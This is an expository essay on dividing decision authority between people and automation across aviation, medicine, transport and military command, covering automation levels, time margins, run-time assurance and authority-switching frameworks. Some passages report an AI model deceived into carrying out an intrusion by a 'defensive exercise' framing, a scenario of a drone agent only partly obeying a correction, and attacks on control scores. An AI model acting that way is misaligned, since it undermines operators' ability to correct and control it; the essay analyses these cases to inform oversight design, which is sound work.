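# Shared rules for human and AI authority in aviation, emergency medicine, autonomous transport and military command

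## Authority between people and machines, and three problems common to four sectors

In human–machine systems, authority is the recognised power to make a decision take effect. It differs from giving advice, which changes nothing until someone accepts it, and from carrying out an order. Aircraft, trains, ships, cars, hospital equipment and weapon systems now contain automatic functions that can choose and perform an action, sometimes before a person could object. Designers, operators and regulators therefore have to settle beforehand whose decision takes effect when a person and a machine could each make one.

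Aviation, emergency medicine, autonomous transport and military command have settled how to divide authority between people and machines in different ways. A shared authority architecture would be a single design for several sectors that sets and records, during operation, whether the human or the machine may decide. Whether such a design could transfer between sectors depends on how similar their urgent decisions are. Comparing those decisions requires some distinctions that everyday language blurs.

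### Advising, deciding, acting and overriding

Advising means recommending an action, deciding means settling that it will happen, and acting means carrying it out. Overriding means cancelling or replacing the other party's decision. A driver with no electronic aids both decides and acts. Automation separates these functions and can assign each to a different party.

TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on airliners, is a clear example of authority divided between a person and a machine, and *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (Inagaki, 2005) analyses it step by step. The device interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses their range, altitude and bearing to work out whether any of them is a threat. If one is, the device selects a climb or a descent and, where the other aircraft also carries TCAS, coordinates the choice so that one climbs and the other descends.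 It then displays the manoeuvre to the pilot, who decides whether to fly it and may disregard the advice when sure that it is wrong. On 1 July 2002 two aircraft with working TCAS collided over southern Germany after one crew descended as advised and the other also descended, against an advisory to climb. Rejecting a TCAS advisory has far more serious consequences than rejecting ordinary advice, because it also upsets the coordinated plan that the other crew is following.

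Combat aircraft can carry an automatic ground collision avoidance system, which goes further by taking control from the pilot. Inagaki explains that the system first gives a "pull up" warning. The computer does nothing more if the pilot responds hard enough, but takes over and flies the recovery if the pilot does not respond. The same machine can therefore advise, decide, act and override the pilot within seconds. Designers can also divide these acts between the pilot and the computer. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) reports a simulator experiment in which the computer located and identified the target while the pilot controlled weapon release. Both this arrangement and full automation gave better tracking than manual operation, but pilots who kept the release decision responded faster on a monitoring task than pilots under full automation.

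Approving an action is also different from being able to make it happen. In *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026), who work for a security company, distinguish between a proposal, its approval, the command that follows, the attempt to execute it and the change in the world. An approved command can still fail because a later component rejects it, while an administrator outside the approval chain may be able to cause the action alone by updating the software or disabling a restriction. Wu and colleagues call this ability to cause the action "authority", whether or not it is legitimate. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) instead defines authority as permission to turn a recommendation into a consequential decision. It attaches that permission to particular actions, so someone may have the right to stop a process but not to redirect it. A recognised power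 to make a decision take effect requires both permission and the ability to cause the action, so neither a captain whose inputs the software ignores nor an intruder in the control system has it.

### In the loop, on the loop, and levels of automation

The most common shorthand for these arrangements places the person in, on or out of the loop. With a human in the loop, the machine acts only after a person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts unless a person stops it. With a human out of the loop, the person neither approves nor stops its actions. Later writers often cite Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, for these terms. The vocabulary has since entered official policy. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) notes that the White House forbids US agencies to use AI that would remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical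 to a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons.

Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 study of remotely operated undersea vehicles, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out an older and finer scale with ten levels of automation. In the later version that Inagaki reprints, the person does everything at level 1, and the computer suggests one action at level 4. At level 5 the computer carries out the suggestion if the person approves (in the loop). At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto the action before the computer takes it (on the loop). At level 7 the computer acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it ignores the person. Inagaki and two colleagues added a level 6.5, at which the computer acts while announcing what it is about to do. They meant it for emergencies that leave no time for a veto but in which an unannounced action would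 startle the operator.

A single number doesn't show which parts of a task are automated. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split the work into four stages, each with its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. On that model, TCAS is highly automated in the first two stages, offers a suggestion in the third and leaves the fourth to the pilot. Europe's aviation regulator has since drawn up its own scale for AI.

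None of these scales explains how authority changes hands. *Human Authority in the Age of Intelligent Systems* (Chirgwin, 2026) makes this criticism of the levels of automation, and adds that an operator may understand a situation perfectly and still not know whether they have the authority to act. *Human-AI Governance (HAIG)* (Engin, 2025) objects that fixed categories cannot follow arrangements that shift in use, and proposes separate continuous scales for decision authority, autonomy and accountability. *Human–AI Handovers* (2026) models a single decision episode as movement between four authority states, each describing the arrangement in force at a given moment. The timing of human authority also varies. INSS's *Losing the Loop*, from the US National Defense University, proposes a scale for military operations on which a person at level 3 oversees the machine and can intervene. At level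 4, human authority lies "upstream", in the design and authorisation of the mission, so a commander may have decided a great deal hours before the event.

### What automation leaves to people

Each of these arrangements assumes that a person can do the tasks left to them. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gave the classic reasons for doubting this. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about chemical and power plants, with some examples from flight decks. The argument begins with the designer, who regards the operator as unreliable, automates whatever can be automated, and leaves the operator the rest, including taking over when something goes wrong.

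Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. A formerly expert operator who has spent months watching a screen may handle the controls like a novice and make the process oscillate. Operators also usually have to take over because something is already wrong, which calls for more skill than routine operation. They need to know what the process is doing at that moment, too. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to learn this, but an operator who has to take over at once has no time to do so.

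The person also cannot simply keep watch in the meantime. Laboratory studies of vigilance had shown that when very little happens, even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching effectively for more than about half an hour. An alarm can take over the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. When a computer decides faster than a person and uses more variables, the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which hardly ever need a person, may need the greatest investment in training.

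Good automation can hide a failure that a person must then handle. In 1985 a Boeing 747 flying on autopilot at 41,000 feet near San Francisco lost power in one engine. In Inagaki's account, the autopilot countered the resulting swing by lowering a wing, while the pilots concentrated on their falling airspeed. When the captain disconnected the autopilot to fly by hand, the aircraft rolled and dived, and he regained control only at 9,500 feet.

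Bainbridge's argument in *Ironies of Automation* suggests regular practice as the remedy, on a realistic simulator where fast reactions matter. She did not conclude that people should do everything by hand, and one study she cites found manual control better on a single simple task but the autopilot better in a busy cockpit simulator. Airlines can require regular practice of their pilots, but nobody requires it of private motorists, and Inagaki warns designers not to assume that these drivers have a professional's knowledge or continual training. An arrangement that depends on a practised human may therefore fail in a car even if it works in a cockpit.

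### Three problems

Temporal compression is the shrinking of the time in which a decision can still change the outcome, to the point where a person may not be able to judge. A collision warning in a car, for example, may come only a few seconds before the impact. The time margin puts a number on the problem:

time margin = time available − (time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act)

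The time available ends when the outcome is fixed, which is usually before the impact. Suppose a ground-proximity warning sounds 25 seconds before an airliner would hit a hillside, and a pull-up works only if it begins at least 8 seconds before impact. The crew then have 17 seconds. If they need 2 seconds to notice the warning, 4 to understand it, 2 to decide and 1 to act, the margin is 17 − 9 = +8 seconds. Now suppose a car's warning sounds 3 seconds before a collision, and the brakes must come on at least 1.5 seconds before it. A driver who was looking at a phone might need 0.6 seconds to notice, 0.6 to understand, 0.4 to decide and 0.4 to act, so the margin is 1.5 − 2.0 = −0.5 seconds. With eyes on the road, the same driver might notice and understand in 0.2 seconds each, which would raise the margin to +0.3 seconds. These response times are only illustrative, since measured times vary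 widely with the task.

The margin thus depends on the person's state as much as on the machine, and a human "on the loop" with a negative margin cannot actually use their veto. Bainbridge made a similar distinction based on how quickly a failure unfolds. An operator can shut a process down by hand if it can be left for several minutes while they work out what is happening, but a failure that unfolds within seconds needs a reliable automatic response. Bainbridge wrote that nobody should build a process if no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

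The second problem is unreliable data. If the clip on a patient's finger slips, the monitor can show a fall in blood oxygen that has not happened. A system that acts on this reading may give unnecessary treatment, but one that has learned to discount such readings may fail to notice when a patient is dying. Data trust is an estimate, made during operation, of how reliable the inputs to a decision are. The estimate is still needed when a person takes over the decision, because that person may be looking at the same faulty reading.

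The remaining problem, human override, is hard because either the human or the machine may be wrong. In 1994 the pilot of an Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya unintentionally commanded a go-around, the manoeuvre for abandoning a landing. The pilot knew that the autopilot was in go-around mode but still meant to land, and did not follow the procedure for cancelling it. As Inagaki recounts, the pilot pushed the nose down while the autopilot, treating the push as a disturbance, trimmed the aircraft further nose-up. The aircraft stalled and crashed. Both the pilot and the autopilot could act on the controls, and nothing settled in time which of them should prevail.

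A right to override is of little use without the means to exercise it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), on robots and other machines that act in the physical world, notes that an emergency button gives little protection when the operator lacks information, training, physical access or time. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) likewise argues that having a person somewhere in the chain is not enough. It asks that staff be able to see which model and data produced an output and to reject that output without breaking the workflow. It also asks that doubtful cases go to a higher level of review and that no output trigger force by itself. The last condition rules out on-the-loop control of weapons, however little time there is.

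### The four sectors

In aviation, autopilots fly most of a typical airline journey, and warning systems detect other aircraft and terrain. The captain is formally in charge. Urgent decisions last from seconds to about a minute. Inagaki gives 15 to 35 seconds between an advisory from the collision avoidance system (TCAS) and the closest approach, and pilots are expected to respond within 5 seconds. He gives 20 to 30 seconds between a ground-proximity warning and a potential collision with terrain.

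In emergency medicine, software interprets heart traces, flags suspected strokes on scans and raises alarms when a patient's condition worsens. The treating clinician is formally in charge, and most of this software only advises. The automated defibrillator is an exception, because it will not deliver a shock unless it detects a heart rhythm that a shock can treat, whatever the rescuer wants. Rescuers have minutes to act in a cardiac arrest, while decisions about a stroke or a severe infection may take from minutes to hours.

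Autonomous transport covers road, rail and sea, which are rather different settings. Many cars can steer and brake under a driver who remains responsible. Driverless taxis shift responsibility towards the operating company, in ways that vary by jurisdiction. Urgent decisions on the road take seconds. Some metro lines run without drivers, and on many main lines a protection system brakes the train if the driver exceeds the permitted speed. A fast train can take more than a minute to stop, so the decision to brake often has to come before anyone on board can see the obstacle. At sea the master is in charge, even when an autopilot is steering, and avoiding a collision usually takes minutes. Inagaki concluded from such differences that no single scheme for shifting control between person and machine works for every mode of transport.

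In military command, software combines sensor reports, identifies possible targets and proposes courses of action. Some air-defence systems can also fire at incoming missiles automatically once operators switch on that mode. A commander holds authority under law and orders, and answers for how subordinates and machines use it. People may have seconds to respond to an incoming missile, minutes or hours to decide on a planned strike, and days to make a campaign decision.

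### Three views on transfer

One view is that a single system for allocating authority can serve all four sectors, with settings adjusted for each. Another is that each sector should keep its own rules on who decides, because those rules grew out of its own hazards, training and law. The third is that the sectors should share methods for analysing, testing and recording decisions, but each sector should allocate authority itself.

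## The case for one shared architecture

Supporters of a shared architecture argue that the same three problems often recur across these fields and call for the same design. A person may have too little time to respond, a warning may rest on a false reading, or the person and the machine may reach opposite conclusions. All three can happen with a terrain warning in a cockpit or an alarm beside a hospital bed, though the technologies have little in common.

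*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) takes roughly this approach to critical infrastructure. It describes four modes of oversight: the machine acts alone, a human is on the loop, a human is in the loop, or a human "in command" sets the goals and limits within which the machine works. It applies these modes to sectors that include energy, transport, health and water. The choice of mode depends on factors such as risk, consequences and response time, and one organisation may need several modes at once. A power grid has to rebalance its load within milliseconds, before anyone could approve it, but its operators can approve each step of restoring service after a failure.

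Supporters also want the system to decide who has authority during operation, because an assignment made beforehand may have little effect in an emergency. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI and security in critical infrastructure, concludes that nominal authority may not give anyone effective control during an incident, partly because AI systems can act faster than people can check and approve their actions.

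Burak Oktenli, a researcher who trained at Georgetown University, argues in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute that the layer that decides who has authority should sit outside the AI system. In November 2025 an AI developer disclosed that attackers had misled a model by presenting their attack as an authorised defensive exercise. The model then carried out most of an intrusion against about thirty organisations. Oktenli concludes that safeguards inside a model are open to the same deception as the model, since whoever shapes its inputs can also shape what it treats as permitted. A separate mechanism should therefore check permission at the point of action, preferably using hardware that the AI system does not control.

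An older case supports the same conclusion, though it involved no attacker. *Human–AI Handovers* recounts that the designers of the Therac-25 radiation machine removed the hardware interlocks of earlier models and relied on software alone to prevent dangerous beam settings. Between 1985 and 1987 the machine gave massive overdoses to at least six patients, and its operators had no way to recognise the unsafe state.

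An external layer governs only permission to act, so it can treat the AI system as a black box. This makes transfer between sectors plausible, because the same kind of layer could go around a triage model or a targeting model without anyone needing to understand how either works internally.

### Run-time assurance: monitor, switch, backup

Engineers already build layers of this kind. In run-time assurance, a simple, verified monitor checks a complex function and switches to a verified backup when a safety limit is near. The best-known version is the Simplex design, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s. A high-performance controller that nobody can fully verify runs the machine most of the time, and a simpler controller that engineers can verify serves as the backup. The monitor repeatedly checks whether the backup could bring the machine to safety from its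 present state, and switches to it while recovery is still possible.

The monitor therefore has to switch to the backup well before the vehicle reaches the danger. Suppose a delivery vehicle is travelling at 10 metres per second towards an obstacle, and its backup can brake at 5 metres per second squared. Stopping takes 10² ÷ (2 × 5) = 10 metres. If the monitor and brakes together need 0.4 seconds to respond, the vehicle travels another 4 metres before it starts to slow, so the monitor must switch at least 14 metres from the obstacle. If it waits until 12 metres, the backup can no longer prevent a collision, even though nothing has visibly gone wrong.

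The standards body ASTM International has a standard practice, F3269, for run-time assurance in aircraft. It was first published in 2017 for unmanned aircraft, and developers can use it to bound the behaviour of functions too complex for conventional verification. The automatic ground collision avoidance system that the US Air Force has flown on F-16s since 2014 follows the same pattern of monitoring, taking over and recovering.

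In its usual form, however, one monitor guards one safety condition and switches between two machine functions. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) describes Simplex and related methods as the nearest technical predecessor of its own proposal, but notes that they typically don't account for human capacity. The proposal adds rules on which components may be used, when to repair or escalate, and how much review people can be expected to do. Adding a person is harder than adding a second backup, because a person may need half a minute to work out what is going on, while a verified controller is ready whenever the monitor switches to it.

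### Four states and the rules for moving between them

*Human–AI Handovers* set out the Dynamic Authority Reversal framework in March 2026. The framework makes the person one of the parties that can hold authority. The person is in the loop in the human-led state, and on the loop in the AI-led state, with a set period to veto each action. Under co-leadership, neither the person nor the AI can act alone, and a documented procedure combines their views. Under mutual override, either party can halt the process until somebody resolves the problem.

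Four kinds of trigger move authority between these states:

- **Data superiority** gives the AI more authority once it has outperformed a baseline by a set margin for long enough, such as 100 consecutive decisions or 24 hours.
- **Contextual judgement** returns authority to the person when the model is too uncertain or the case is too unlike its training data.
- **A risk threshold** halts the process or returns it to the person when the possible harm exceeds a limit.
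- **An ethics override** does the same when a law, professional code or similar constraint requires it.

With a single threshold, small fluctuations in performance could make authority switch back and forth. The framework therefore sets different thresholds for entering and leaving a state. In its example, the AI takes the lead when its performance advantage reaches 0.07 and loses it only when the advantage falls to 0.03. Between those values, whoever is leading continues to lead. Engineers call this gap hysteresis, and household thermostats use it to avoid repeatedly switching the boiler on and off. A timer also limits how long any state can last without human review. A log records the state, the trigger, the thresholds in force, the people and systems involved, the explanations and the actions.

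The paper illustrates this logic with a hypothetical example in which an AI system screens chest X-rays for pneumonia. At first a radiologist decides every case. An audit of 500 routine cases then shows that the AI is 8% more accurate than the radiologist when its confidence is above 0.95. From then on, the AI's diagnosis stands in such cases unless the radiologist overrides it within 60 seconds. Later the AI reports a confidence of 0.97 for a patient with a recorded history of atypical presentations. A separate detector for unfamiliar cases halts the process, and the radiologist decides.

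These triggers work on different timescales. Showing that the AI is more accurate takes hundreds of cases, so this evidence can change a standing arrangement but cannot help in an emergency that lasts seconds. The detector for unfamiliar cases can act on a single patient. Halting is safe in this example because the diagnosis can wait, whereas an aircraft close to the ground cannot stop while people resolve a disagreement.

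*Human–AI Handovers* claims that organisations can adapt the framework to different regulations by changing thresholds and timers, without redesigning it. It warns that generic thresholds may not fit local performance, and it has a committee set them because a lower threshold gives the AI more power. The paper also proposes that shifting authority produces better decisions than fixed roles, but none of its ten propositions has been tested yet.

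### Authority that follows sensor trust

*Authority-Governed UAV Autonomy for Contested Environments* (Oktenli, 2026) describes a drone whose control system estimates how far its sensors can be trusted, calculates from that how much authority the drone should have, and forces a fixed recovery procedure if trust collapses.

The trust estimate uses Dempster–Shafer theory, a way of combining evidence that allows part of the belief to remain uncommitted. Suppose a satellite receiver gives 0.8 support to the drone being on course, a motion sensor gives 0.7 support to its being off course, and each leaves the rest of its belief uncommitted. The conflict between them is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. A conflict this high is a sign that one sensor has failed or that somebody is feeding it false signals, but it does not show which sensor is wrong.

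In an undated research proposal to DARPA, the US defence research agency, Oktenli, in *Quantifying the Sim-to-Real Governance Gap*, gives the formula for the next step:

authority = base authority × gate × damping × sensor trust

The gate depends on the level of trust, and the damping depends on how trust is changing. Because the terms are multiplied, a very low value in any of them removes most of the machine's authority. The proposal divides the result into four levels. At A3 the vehicle has full autonomy, at A2 it may move at half speed, and at A1 it may return home at quarter speed. At A0 it loses all authority and its motors stop. Whether a fallback is safe depends on the machine, since stopping the motors is usually safe for a ground vehicle but would make a hovering drone fall.

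Oktenli's *Authority-Governed Assured Autonomy Rover Testbed* applies the same levels to a small wheeled robot. The rover loses authority when trust falls below 0.6 and regains it only when trust rises above 0.8 and a minimum waiting time has passed. To prevent rapid switching, its level can change no more than twice in any 10 seconds. If the rover has to step down one level at a time, this limit could delay the third step of a sudden drop from A3 to A0.

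For weapons, Oktenli adds a stricter rule in the Modern War Institute article. A system might gather more sensor data or reposition itself without asking, but a strike that risks irreversible harm requires a person's explicit authorisation. The system waits for a limited period and aborts if authorisation does not arrive. This reverses the usual on-the-loop arrangement, in which the system proceeds unless a person objects. Aborting by default suits actions that are safe to leave undone, but a pull-up to avoid a hillside needs the opposite default. A shared architecture could therefore include a rule for when the person does not respond, but could not fix in advance whether the system should then act or abort.

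The evidence for these designs comes from simulation. The drone results rest on 250 runs in a web browser, covering five scenarios such as false satellite signals and lost communications. The simulated system detected a collapse in trust in under 200 milliseconds and changed authority level in about 150 milliseconds, but those times come from the simulation's clock, not a flying drone. The DARPA proposal reports 350 runs across seven scenarios, in which Oktenli's design took unsafe actions 3.4% of the time, compared with 18.7% for Simplex switching and 42.3% for a simple on-off threshold.

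That comparison is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. For the planned physical tests, the proposal defines an unsafe action as a command that exceeds the speed or turning rate allowed at the current authority level. If the simulations used the same definition, a low figure means that the vehicle mostly obeyed the limits set by Oktenli's own design, which does not necessarily mean fewer collisions. A program that checks every reachable state of a specification also confirmed eight safety properties across 48,751 states. This is good evidence that the switching logic follows its rules, but it cannot show that the trust estimates it uses are right.

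Oktenli proposes 75 runs on a $484 physical rover, with faults such as a blocked distance sensor and a phantom obstacle. The design would pass one test if its rate of unsafe actions on the rover were at most three times the simulated rate of 3.4%, or about 10%. The proposal describes the rover as operational, but the project's own page lists assembly as under way and physical testing as still to come. According to Oktenli, nobody has published a dataset of continuous authority changes on a physical autonomous platform under controlled attack. The real-world record of run-time assurance therefore cannot count as evidence for graded authority, which nobody has shown to work in this form outside a simulator.

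### A score for human control

Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, measures how much control people still have over military AI agents, which are systems that interpret instructions, make plans and use tools. The Control Quality Score combines six measures, each between 0 (no control) and 1 (full control):

- **n₁:** how closely the agent's interpretation of an instruction matches what the operator meant
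- **n₂:** how far a correction changes the agent's behaviour, relative to the change intended
- **n₃:** how closely the agent's confidence in its assessments matches the operator's
- **n₄:** how much remains of a fixed budget for irreversible actions
- **n₅:** how recently the agent and operator last confirmed a shared picture of the situation
- **n₆:** what share of a group of agents still responds and behaves as ordered

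The overall score is the lowest of the six:

control quality = min(n₁, n₂, n₃, n₄, n₅, n₆)

Above 0.8, the mission continues normally, and between 0.6 and 0.8, the commander checks more often. From 0.4 to 0.6, the agents may take only reversible actions. From 0.2 to 0.4, they hold their position and need explicit authorisation for each action, and below 0.2, they enter a predefined safe state. A layer outside the agent enforces these restrictions, as in Oktenli's designs.

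Sahoo illustrates the score with eight surveillance drones watching a river crossing. The score starts at 0.92. After 23 minutes, an adversary introduces false sensor data that suggests a valuable target, and three drones become confident of an assessment the operator has not endorsed. The score falls to 0.64. At 28 minutes, the commander tells the drones to disregard the target. Two of the three comply. The third acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere. The score falls to 0.58, which limits all eight drones to reversible actions. At 33 minutes, the commander resets the third drone's contested beliefs to neutral and has it rebuild them from approved sources, which raises the score to 0.71. After a routine check at 45 minutes, the score is 0.86.

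The numbers come from a scenario that Sahoo constructed, and they are not fully consistent. The budget measure, n₄, is 0.71 after 33 minutes. Irreversible actions can only reduce the remaining budget, so the overall score could not have reached 0.86 unless the commander had added to the budget. The framework permits this, but Sahoo does not mention it in the scenario. Sahoo also scales n₂ inconsistently. A correction that achieves 92% of its intended effect scores 0.92 at the start, but one that achieves 40% scores 0.67 at 28 minutes. On the first scale, the lowest score would have been 0.40, at the threshold of a stricter level of control.

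Another drawback of taking the minimum is that it scores one moderate failure the same as several simultaneous ones, even though several are probably more dangerous. Sahoo writes that the score captured the combined effect of the drone's false belief and its resistance to correction, but a minimum reflects only the lowest measure. At 28 minutes n₃ was 0.58 and n₂ was 0.67, so the score would still have been 0.58 if the drone had obeyed perfectly. Taking the minimum does ensure that five good results cannot hide a bad one.

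### When the operator is wrong

The score fell to 0.58 because of n₃, which depends on the gap between the agent's confidence and the operator's. On the scenario's scale, a value of 0.58 means a gap of 0.42. Suppose the operator sees a 10% chance that the target is real, and the drone puts it at 52%. In Sahoo's scenario the operator is right, because the data are false. If the data were genuine and the operator were relying on an old report, the gap and the score would be the same, and the drones would face the same restrictions. A commander who then reset the drone's beliefs would erase the better assessment.

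Sahoo recognises that an operator may be mistaken or compromised, but requires the agent to defer unless deferring would break a fixed safety constraint. Higher-level monitoring is supposed to catch a compromised operator, but none of the six measures tests the operator's judgement. Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* argues that override is not a reliable basis for life-and-death decisions when the person relies on intuition shaped by stress, fatigue or incomplete perception. In the 2002 mid-air collision over Germany, one crew flew against an advisory that would have separated the aircraft. A score based on agreement would have fallen when the crew did this, and a rule of deference would have favoured the crew.

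Oktenli's technical report *HMAA — Hierarchical Mission Authority Architecture* (2026) comes closer to dealing with this. Its authority calculation includes operator quality alongside sensor trust, confidence in the context and the level of threat. But it combines all four into one number, so a weak operator with good sensors and a strong operator with bad sensors could get similar values, even though the two situations call for opposite responses.

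Disagreement is still a useful warning that the operator or the machine is wrong. It can justify rechecking the data and, where waiting is safe, limiting the machine to reversible steps, but resetting the machine's beliefs requires independent evidence that the operator is right. Adversaries could also exploit such a score through what Sahoo calls "denial-of-governance" attacks, which feed in misleading data to lower the score and force working systems into restricted modes. The proposed defences include varying the thresholds slightly and keeping their exact values secret, but secrecy would also make it harder for operators to predict when they will receive control.

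### A generic architecture in five parts

The designs overlap enough to suggest a generic architecture with five parts: data trust, time margin, severity and reversibility, authority state with fallback, and a record.

Data trust should come from evidence such as agreement between sensors, similarity to tested conditions and past performance. The machine's own statement of confidence is a poor substitute, as the X-ray example showed. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, makes the same separation in a model that gives an AI recommendation more or less weight as evidence about its quality changes:

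action = weight × AI recommendation + (1 − weight) × reference recommendation

In synthetic tests, this policy performed best when the AI's quality was fragile, improving or high. A simpler rule that moved straight towards the reference did better when the AI was persistently poor. Dixon also tested the approach on historical market data. Blending two recommendations makes sense for an investment portfolio, but it would be disastrous if one recommendation were to climb and the other to descend, because the average is to fly level. Urgent physical decisions therefore usually need distinct authority states.

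Recent history can also inform data trust. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in records of AI agents at work, models that took account of earlier errors predicted later ones better than matched models that did not. One of the paper's two tests covered only 52 incidents in 78 coding sessions. In separate synthetic experiments, a learned policy that switched between human-directed and autonomous operation did better than using either one throughout. The policy assumes that the supervisor learns of each error promptly, which is often untrue of the most harmful errors.

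The time margin is the least developed part of these designs. The radiologist in the X-ray example has 60 seconds to object, even when busy with another patient. A shared architecture would have to work out the margin for that particular person. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends matching the response to the remaining physical margin and the severity of the consequences. A slightly uncertain robot might slow down or look again, while one that has lost a safety-critical sensor may need to switch to its fallback at once.

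Severity and reversibility determine what the machine may do when trust or time is short. Sahoo scores each action from 0, for fully reversible actions such as reading a database, to 1, for actions such as transmitting a weapons release. Adding up the scores matters because a series of harmless-looking steps can produce serious harm, as Oktenli also points out. Trust, time and severity then determine the authority state, and each state needs a fallback in case no valid decision arrives. The record should show who or what was in control, when this changed and on what information. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds to this record whether the party receiving control actually took it.

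A chemical plant, which lies outside the four sectors, can show how the parts work together, using illustrative numbers. Pressure is rising in a vessel, and the options are to vent gas into the air, which is irreversible, or to shut the unit down, which is costly but safe. A shutdown takes 20 seconds to work, and the operator needs 50 seconds to notice, understand, decide and act. Data trust counts as high above 0.8 and low below 0.6. Once trust has been low, it must rise above 0.8 before the machine regains full authority.

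| Situation | Data trust | Time margin | Authority state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three sensors agree that pressure will reach the limit in 90 seconds | 0.9 | 90 − 20 − 50 = +20 s | Human decides |
| One sensor now gives only 50 seconds | 0.5 | 50 − 20 − 50 = −20 s | Machine may take only reversible steps |
| The machine closes the feed valve, and the worst reading improves to 130 seconds | 0.7 | 130 − 20 − 50 = +60 s | Human decides; machine still limited to reversible steps |
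| The operator has not responded after a further 110 seconds | 0.7 | None left | Fallback: automatic shutdown |

In the second row, the operator has too little time to act, and the data are too doubtful for the machine to vent the gas. Closing the feed valve is reversible and gives the operator the time needed. If trust had stayed at 0.9 while the margin turned negative, the rules could have let the machine shut the unit down immediately and announce the shutdown. The record would include the conflicting readings, each change of state and the operator's silence.

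The example works because the plant has a safe shutdown and a reversible step that gains time. The architecture can use both, but it cannot create them where they do not exist. The trust thresholds and the operator's 50 seconds also have to come from tests at that plant.

### How far a general framework can go

*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) offers a broader candidate for a shared framework. Meaningful human control, a concept from the debate over autonomous weapons, concerns how people can remain responsible for a system they are not operating directly. It has two conditions. "Tracing" requires at least one person involved in the system's design or operation who understands it, can act and accepts moral responsibility for what it does. "Tracking" requires the system's behaviour to respond to human reasons and intentions.

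Calvert, a transport researcher at Delft University of Technology, reviewed work on defence, automated driving and healthcare and derived a framework for any autonomous technology. The technology, its user and any remote supervisor are at the centre. Designers, user training and the operating environment form the next layer, and regulators and society are beyond them. To adapt the framework, a sector identifies its own legal and practical constraints, defines its risks and the points where people must intervene, and then tests the result with those affected.

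This framework covers more of the people who shape a decision than the run-time designs do, including those who act months beforehand, but it is much less specific about the decision itself. Calvert writes that the details of joint human–machine control, which the run-time designs are meant to generalise, are "too application specific to be explicitly generalised".

Two papers show that general frameworks that insist on human accountability can still lead to opposite rules for what happens when a doctor does not respond to an AI diagnosis. In Calvert's healthcare example, physicians might have to review and approve every AI diagnosis before deciding on treatment. In the X-ray example from *Human–AI Handovers*, the AI's diagnosis stands if the radiologist does not object within 60 seconds. A hospital choosing between these rules would have to rely on its own test results, staffing and legal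 duties.

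## Existing rules in aviation and autonomous transport

Supporters of letting each sector set its own rules on authority argue that if a hospital has to supply its own thresholds, staffing and legal duties before it can use a general framework, it might as well keep its own rules on authority too. They say a sector's rules record what has gone wrong there, how often, and what the people involved have trained to do, and that adding a general framework could weaken those rules.

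In 2002, two aircraft collided over southern Germany after one crew obeyed an air traffic controller and descended against an advisory from its collision-avoidance system, TCAS. The controller did not know about the advisory. In response, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body for civil aviation, changed its procedures in 2003 so that pilots follow the advisory even when a controller tells them otherwise. The rule works because TCAS coordinates its advisories to both aircraft and airline crews practise the response. A hospital that gave bedside alarms the same priority over nurses would harm patients, because many of those alarms are false.

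Risk targets don't transfer easily either. Aviation targets limit failures per flight hour, while road statistics usually count deaths per distance travelled. US roads had about 1.2 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2024. At an average of 30 miles per hour, that is roughly 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of driving, about 360 times the maximum rate that aviation rules allow for any one system failure that would destroy an airliner. Part of the difficulty is that the first figure counts deaths and the second counts system failures. Emergency medicine has no comparable hourly rate, since patients may die even when everybody treats them correctly.

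A general layer would also add a point of failure. If it sat between an autopilot and the controls, a fault could block a correct manoeuvre, so the layer would need as much evidence of reliability as the most critical function it could block. A layer tested only to the standard of a hospital's advisory software would make an aircraft less safe.

### How aviation turns severity into evidence

Aviation's rules start from the consequences of failure. Engineers follow ARP4754B, a guideline from the standards body SAE International for developing aircraft systems, and use the analysis methods in its companion, ARP4761A. They list the aircraft's functions, ask what would happen if each one stopped or malfunctioned, and put the result in one of five classes. For large aeroplanes, each class has a development assurance level, which determines how much evidence the developers must produce. Every class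 but the lowest also has a target probability.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, or a few serious or fatal injuries | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or extra work for the crew | 10⁻⁵ | C |
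| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin | 10⁻³ | D |
| No safety effect | None | No target | E |

The strictest target came from accident statistics. When regulators set it, serious accidents were happening about once per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that an airliner has about 100 possible failures that could destroy it, and divided the total among them:

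10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

Suppose losing a flight-control function would crash the aircraft. The failure is catastrophic, so the target is 10⁻⁹ and the level is A. One computer that fails once in 100,000 hours misses the target by a factor of 10,000. The probability that two independent computers both fail in the same one-hour flight is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, which meets the target. A separate rule forbids any single failure from causing a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

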